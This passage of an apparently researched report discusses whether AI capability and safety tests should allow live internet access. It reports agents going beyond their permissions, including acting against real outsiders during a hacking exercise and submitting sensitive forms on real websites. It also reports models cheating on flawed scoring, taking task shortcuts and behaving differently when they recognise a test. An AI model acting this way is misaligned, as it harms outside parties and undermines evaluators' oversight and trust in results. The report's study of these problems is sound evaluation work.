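AISI paused its riskiest hacking evaluations after its own incident. In its August report, it promised tighter network controls, live monitoring and a review of how it designs evaluations. It also promised to check that agents could solve each task by the intended route, and to make staff justify internet access for each evaluation instead of allowing it by default. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), dated 1 October, reports that the institute had made the three main changes and could resume most of its evaluations.

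Anthropic's August practices still allowed internet access for some tests. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed further problems, including cases where Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some involved US government websites. Anthropic judged the cases much less severe than the earlier incidents and found minimal real-world impact.

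Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since cut live web access for internal evaluations. Europa Press reports in *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) that the cut covers all of Anthropic's evaluations until the company can guarantee control of its agents.

In November the Australian government published its own guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, for organisations that test AI systems' hacking abilities. It warns against relying only on instructions or a model's built-in safeguards. It also recommends rehearsing an emergency shutdown, so that operators know they can stop a test if the isolation fails.

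## When is it better to leave the internet open?

The main argument for open access is that people use AI systems online, so a test should show what the systems can do online. A coding agent at work can look something up when it gets stuck, as programmers usually do. In a sealed test, it has to manage without online manuals or bug reports.

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten research questions in mathematics for anyone to try on an AI system. They allowed "unfettered access to outside resources such as Internet searches" to bring the test closer to real use.

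Cutting a test off from the internet can hide much of a model's ability. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score on BrowseComp more than tripled when the model could search. BrowseComp is an extreme case because it tests searching, but a low score can do more harm on a test of dangerous abilities. If a model can break into a company's network only after downloading a common hacking tool, an offline test would make it look harmless. AISI left its hacking exercise online for this reason, and some of the agents then acted against real outsiders.

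An evaluator can learn what a sealed test is missing by recording the connections that agents try to make. CAISI plans to keep monitoring these attempts to check that its restrictions are still properly balanced. If agents repeatedly try to access the same manual, the evaluator can install a copy. A stored copy won't help, however, when a task requires current information, such as finding today's cheapest flight.

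### Can a model tell that it is in a test?

The other argument for open access is that a sealed test looks artificial. An agent that has to launch an online shop may find that only one hosting service works and that the service is an imitation. It may conclude that it is being tested and behave differently than it would for a real customer.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) measures this awareness by whether a model mentions a test without prompting and whether it can identify one when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) examined identification by asking 12 models to judge whether records came from tests or real use. Given one record of each kind, the four openly available models would pick out the test about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Three leading models rated records from some benchmarks as more than 83% likely, on average, to be tests.

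The judgement also depended on what the researchers asked. GPT-5.4 judged records from a small version of SWE-bench and from GDPval, a set of tasks modelled on professional work. Scores were 0.05 or less when the researchers asked about the motivation behind the records, and above 0.89 when they asked about the records' origin. The model apparently saw the tasks as real work and still recognised where they came from.

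A model's ability to spot a test matters only if it changes how the model behaves. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models, working as agents on long tasks, responded to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests, so the tests made them look less safe than they were in use.

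Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the test did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved its success rate substantially in opposite directions, and the gaps were largest in the models that most often stated the wrong purpose. For example, an agent that finds a locked folder might break in because it thinks the evaluator wants to see resourcefulness, when the evaluator wants to see whether it will stop.

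A newer model did react to the mere mention of a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. One extra line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour reduced this to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. These figures come from a single task and a couple of days' work, which the post calls "very tentative". On a coding task with known flaws in its scoring, Fable 5.2 still cheated.

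Researchers can also change how aware a model is of being tested by altering its internal activity while it runs, a technique called steering. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) reported that the effects of steering differed between models. Qwen3 carried out twice as many harmful tasks when steering made it less aware of the test.

Awareness therefore made some models look safer and may have made others look less safe, so an evaluator can't correct for it with a standard adjustment. In its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs that awareness had shaped a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). But the report gives little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside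 evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model so often spoke of being tested.

Nearly all of this evidence is about how models behave. It gives little reason to think that a model's score on a mathematics exam depends on whether it recognises the exam, although a model could in principle do badly on purpose.

Opening the network probably wouldn't stop models from recognising evaluations either. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness in openly available models depended on how plausible the task was rather than how realistic the scenario was. Some tasks are recognisable as tests because nobody yet trusts a model with that kind of work. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes Claude Opus 4.6 recognising BrowseComp while it was using the live web.

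Steering, which adjusts a model's internal workings, may be a better remedy, and it works in a sealed test. Hua et al. (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to add a certain kind of note to its code more often in tests than in ordinary use. Steering suppressed the difference, even though the researchers derived the adjustment from the model before this training. But they had trained the habit in deliberately, and a habit that a model picks up in ordinary training may be harder to remove. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack.

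### What a search engine can hide

Opponents of open access reply that a system can use search to cover up an ability it lacks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument while proposing a measure of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches a well-educated adult across the full range of mental abilities. The measure divides those abilities into ten groups worth 10 points each. GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100, including 0 for storing new long-term memories and 4 for retrieving what it had learned.

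They argue that search tools hide two weaknesses in AI models. The first is that models can't reliably recall facts from their training, which users don't notice because the model can look the facts up. The second is that models have no lasting memory of their own experience. An assistant can find a client's address on the web, but it can't find out there that the client rejected a similar design last month.

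Developers often make up for the missing memory by giving the model a very long text to read before each task, including a record of earlier work. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a workaround too. It is expensive, and they argue that it fails when a task depends on days or weeks of accumulated experience.

GPT-5 dates from 2025, and later models may well score higher, but the argument doesn't depend on its exact scores. A more serious objection is that people also rely on notes and reference books. Patients don't mind when a doctor checks a dose before writing a prescription. If a system will always have a search engine, its users may have little reason to care where its knowledge is stored.

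Evaluators have a reason to test a system's recall without search, because search can fail. The connection may be down, the information may be private, or the top result may be wrong. A system with poor recall is less able to notice a false page because it has nothing to compare the page with. Someone who tests the system only with search will not learn about this weakness until it causes a mistake.

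Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting a score for each ability alongside the total, since a system could score 90% overall and still be unable to store any new memories. An evaluator can similarly report separate scores with and without search.

### The model or the whole system?

Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides want to measure different things. Hendrycks and colleagues want to know what the model can do by itself, which is harder to measure when it can use a search engine. A company choosing a research assistant wants to know how well the whole product works, including its search.

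Tools can greatly change a result even when they supply no outside information. First Proof, now a series of tests run by mathematicians, compares single models with what it calls harnesses. A harness is software that splits a problem into steps, checks the work and calls one or more models many times. First Proof (2026) reports these results for an OpenAI model used directly and for ProofCouncil, a harness built by an academic team. The OpenAI model was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in June and GPT-6 Astra in October.

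| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model alone | 5 of 10 problems, $117 | 7 of 10 problems, $36 |
| ProofCouncil | 7 of 10 problems, $3,200 | 9 of 10 problems, $1,888 |

In October, the two extra problems cost about $926 each, while GPT-6 Astra alone cost about $5 for each problem it solved. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil also used two Claude models and one from Google, so the harness's score doesn't measure GPT-6 Astra alone either.

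Whether to test the model or the system is therefore a separate question from whether to leave the internet open. An evaluator can seal off a whole harness, including its calculators and checking programs, and still measure the system. Search is the difficult tool because it can find a manual that the customer's system will also have, but it can also find the answer to the test question, and no such answer will exist for the customer's new problem.

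### Running the same test three times

To separate the two, an evaluator can give the system the same questions under three conditions.

| Condition | Example score |
|---|---|
| Offline | 50 |
| Web open, pages with answers blocked | 62 |
| Web fully open | 70 |

In this example, useful lookup is worth 62 − 50 = 12 points and answer-finding is worth 70 − 62 = 8 points.

An evaluator who had only the offline and fully open scores would know that the web added 20 points but not how many came from copying. Calculating *f*, the share of otherwise unsolved questions whose answers the system finds, from those two scores would count all 20 points as found answers and give 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40. Starting from the blocked run instead gives 0.08 / 0.38, or about 0.21. Cursor's tests of coding agents had no blocked run, so the 14 points that Claude Opus 4.8 lost may include some that it had earned by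 reading manuals.

This method depends on how well the block works. If the block misses some copies of the answers and these add 3 points to the middle score, a complete block would have produced a score of 59.

| | With the leaky block | With a complete block |
|---|---|---|
| Useful lookup | 62 − 50 = 12 | 59 − 50 = 9 |
| Answer-finding | 70 − 62 = 8 | 70 − 59 = 11 |

The 3 points come from answers found online, but the evaluator counts them as useful lookup. With a leaky block, the evaluator overstates the value of lookup by 3 points and understates that of answer-finding by the same amount, while the total stays at 20. This is probably the more common error, since blocklists tend to miss copies.

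A block can also be too broad. Blocking all of GitHub removes manuals and examples along with the published repairs, which lowers the middle score and has the opposite effect. Reading the transcripts of the blocked run can reveal both mistakes.

Answer pages alone may also have been able to add more than the 8 points, because some of the 12 questions that the system solved with ordinary pages may have published answers too. If the system could have found answers to five of them, answer pages alone would have added 13 points.

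The evaluator also needs many questions. If the runs are treated as independent, each of the two differences has a standard error of about 7 points with 100 questions, so chance could easily account for the 8-point difference. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 2 points.

### Problems that nobody has solved

Blocking access is unnecessary if the answers aren't online. The simplest way to guarantee this is to use problems that nobody is known to have solved.

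Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* contains 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A system solves a problem by proving or disproving the statement in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Five AI systems had a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none.

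A test can't rank entrants if most of them score zero. A wider selection of problems helps a little. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri et al., 2026) describes an agent that used Lean to resolve 9 of 353 open Erdős problems and prove 44 of 492 conjectures (about 9%) from an online encyclopedia of number sequences.

Adamczewski and Bloom designed their test partly in response to the mathematician Terence Tao, who had complained that with AI mathematics "successes are announced and failures are not". A fixed list of problems makes the failures visible, but it doesn't prevent contamination, because part or all of a solution may be in an old paper that nobody has connected with the problem. It can be hard to tell whether a system that finds the paper is copying an answer or doing legitimate research by combining known results.

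Scoring is slow when a proof isn't in Lean. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% came with a complete Lean proof, which leaves more than 200 for people to check. Within days, three proofs were withdrawn and 14 others needed repairs. Even with a Lean proof, someone has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the original problem.

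A system can also prove something other than what was asked. ProofCouncil's developers tried it on 30 problems from researchers, mostly at ETH Zurich, and three Erdős problems. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes two answers that correctly solved easier versions of the problems. An expert has to read the question as carefully as the proof to catch this.

Unsolved problems can also be solved later. Once OpenAI had published its results, a system with web access could look them up, so any test that included those problems would have to drop them or block the solutions.

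### First Proof's sealed solutions

When a solution is kept sealed, the evaluator has an answer that isn't online. For First Proof, mathematicians contribute problems they have solved in their own research but not published. These problems are usually smaller than famous open ones, and the evaluator knows that a fairly short proof exists.

In the first round, in February 2026, the organisers published ten questions and kept the answers encrypted for about a week. They invited people to try the questions on AI systems and share the results online. This made the test easy to join, but a system tried at the end of the week could have found earlier attempts. The organisers also could not check whether a person had helped.

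Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the next round themselves, as described in *First Proof Second Batch*. They gave each of four systems a new cloud computer and 24 hours, with no human help. The solutions were unpublished, but the test was partly open because the computers could use the internet to call the models and, to a limited extent, fetch material such as papers.

Before choosing the ten problems, the contributors tried the candidates on several models. They dropped one because a model immediately reduced it to a published result, and another because a model searched and found a paper from which the answer followed quickly. If kept, both would have tested search more than problem-solving.

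At least one system gave an acceptable solution to seven of the ten problems. For one of them, a system found a new approach that impressed the referees. Although the sealed solution to Problem 2 hadn't leaked, three systems solved the problem by adapting a proof that its contributor had already published for a similar one. Some of them copied the paper's terms and labels without citing it. Mathematicians also adapt earlier proofs, so the result still has some value, but it is weaker evidence that the systems could have found the main idea themselves.

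By October 2026, each of the ten new problems had been solved by at least one of the five systems. The entrant built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, solved none and cost about $2,000. With only ten problems, one lucky or unlucky result changes a score by 10 percentage points, so the gap between ProofCouncil's nine and GPT-6 Astra's seven is only weak evidence that ProofCouncil would do better on other problems. The gap between GPT-6 Astra's seven and the Kimi K3 entrant's zero is much harder to explain by luck.

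More problems would help, but they are scarce. The organisers estimate that a typical mathematician might come up with only a few suitable questions a year, and they can't reuse problems after publishing a round. The October test also needed 30 expert reviewers, who met for two days. Even experts can't always settle a score. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reported the best result in June as "six or seven" out of ten.

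### Private and newly written questions

An evaluator can reuse questions by keeping them private. FrontierMath, an older collection from the research group Epoch AI, has several hundred difficult mathematics problems, of which only 12 are public. Every problem in the collection has a short answer that a computer can grade, so scoring takes far less work than for First Proof.

A model's developer may have access to questions that are kept off the web. *First Proof* (Abouzaid and colleagues) notes that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has some of the problems and solutions. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained on them, but an outsider comparing OpenAI's models with others has to trust that it didn't. Outsiders also can't check private questions for mistakes.

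Testing a model on its developer's server can also reveal the questions, because they have to be sent to that server. When First Proof's organisers tried out their first questions, they switched off the option that let the companies train on their chats. By their reading of the terms, Google would still keep the chats for three days and OpenAI for 30. In the next round, they used connections on which the companies kept no data. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wasn't available through such a connection, so they left it out of the preliminary checks.

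LiveBrowseComp relied on new questions instead, and its agents could answer almost none of them from memory. But the questions depended on facts that were already online, so the agents were meant to find the answers.

Rewording an old question takes less work than writing a new one. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend it to check whether a model has memorised a test. It is less useful when the web is open, because a good search agent can still find the old answer using the new wording.

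### Questions about the future

The internet can stay open when a system is forecasting events that haven't happened yet, such as a future election, because nobody can look up the result. The system can search the live web before it makes a forecast, without the date filters that tests on past events need. The evaluator records the forecast and waits for the result.

The wait can be long because forecasts have to be compared over many questions. In Wang and colleagues' tests on past events, the scores of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 with the screened web correspond to Brier scores of about 0.174 and 0.181. If the difference between their Brier scores has a standard deviation of 0.1 from question to question, an evaluator would need about 700 independent questions for the average difference to be twice its standard error. At 50 questions a month, that would take 14 months, and both companies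 would probably have released newer models by then.

Questions about the nearer future can be scored sooner, but they change what the test measures. Someone who is good at forecasting tomorrow's share price may be poor at forecasting next year's wars. Forecasts about the same event also tend to be right or wrong together, so 20 questions about one election provide much less evidence than 20 about unrelated events.

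An open connection also lets a system copy other people's forecasts. Bookmakers and prediction markets publish odds on many elections and sports matches, and a system that repeats them may score well without any judgement of its own. This is fine for a customer who just wants a good forecast. But an evaluator who wants to measure the system's own judgement has to block those sites, though news articles often quote the same odds.
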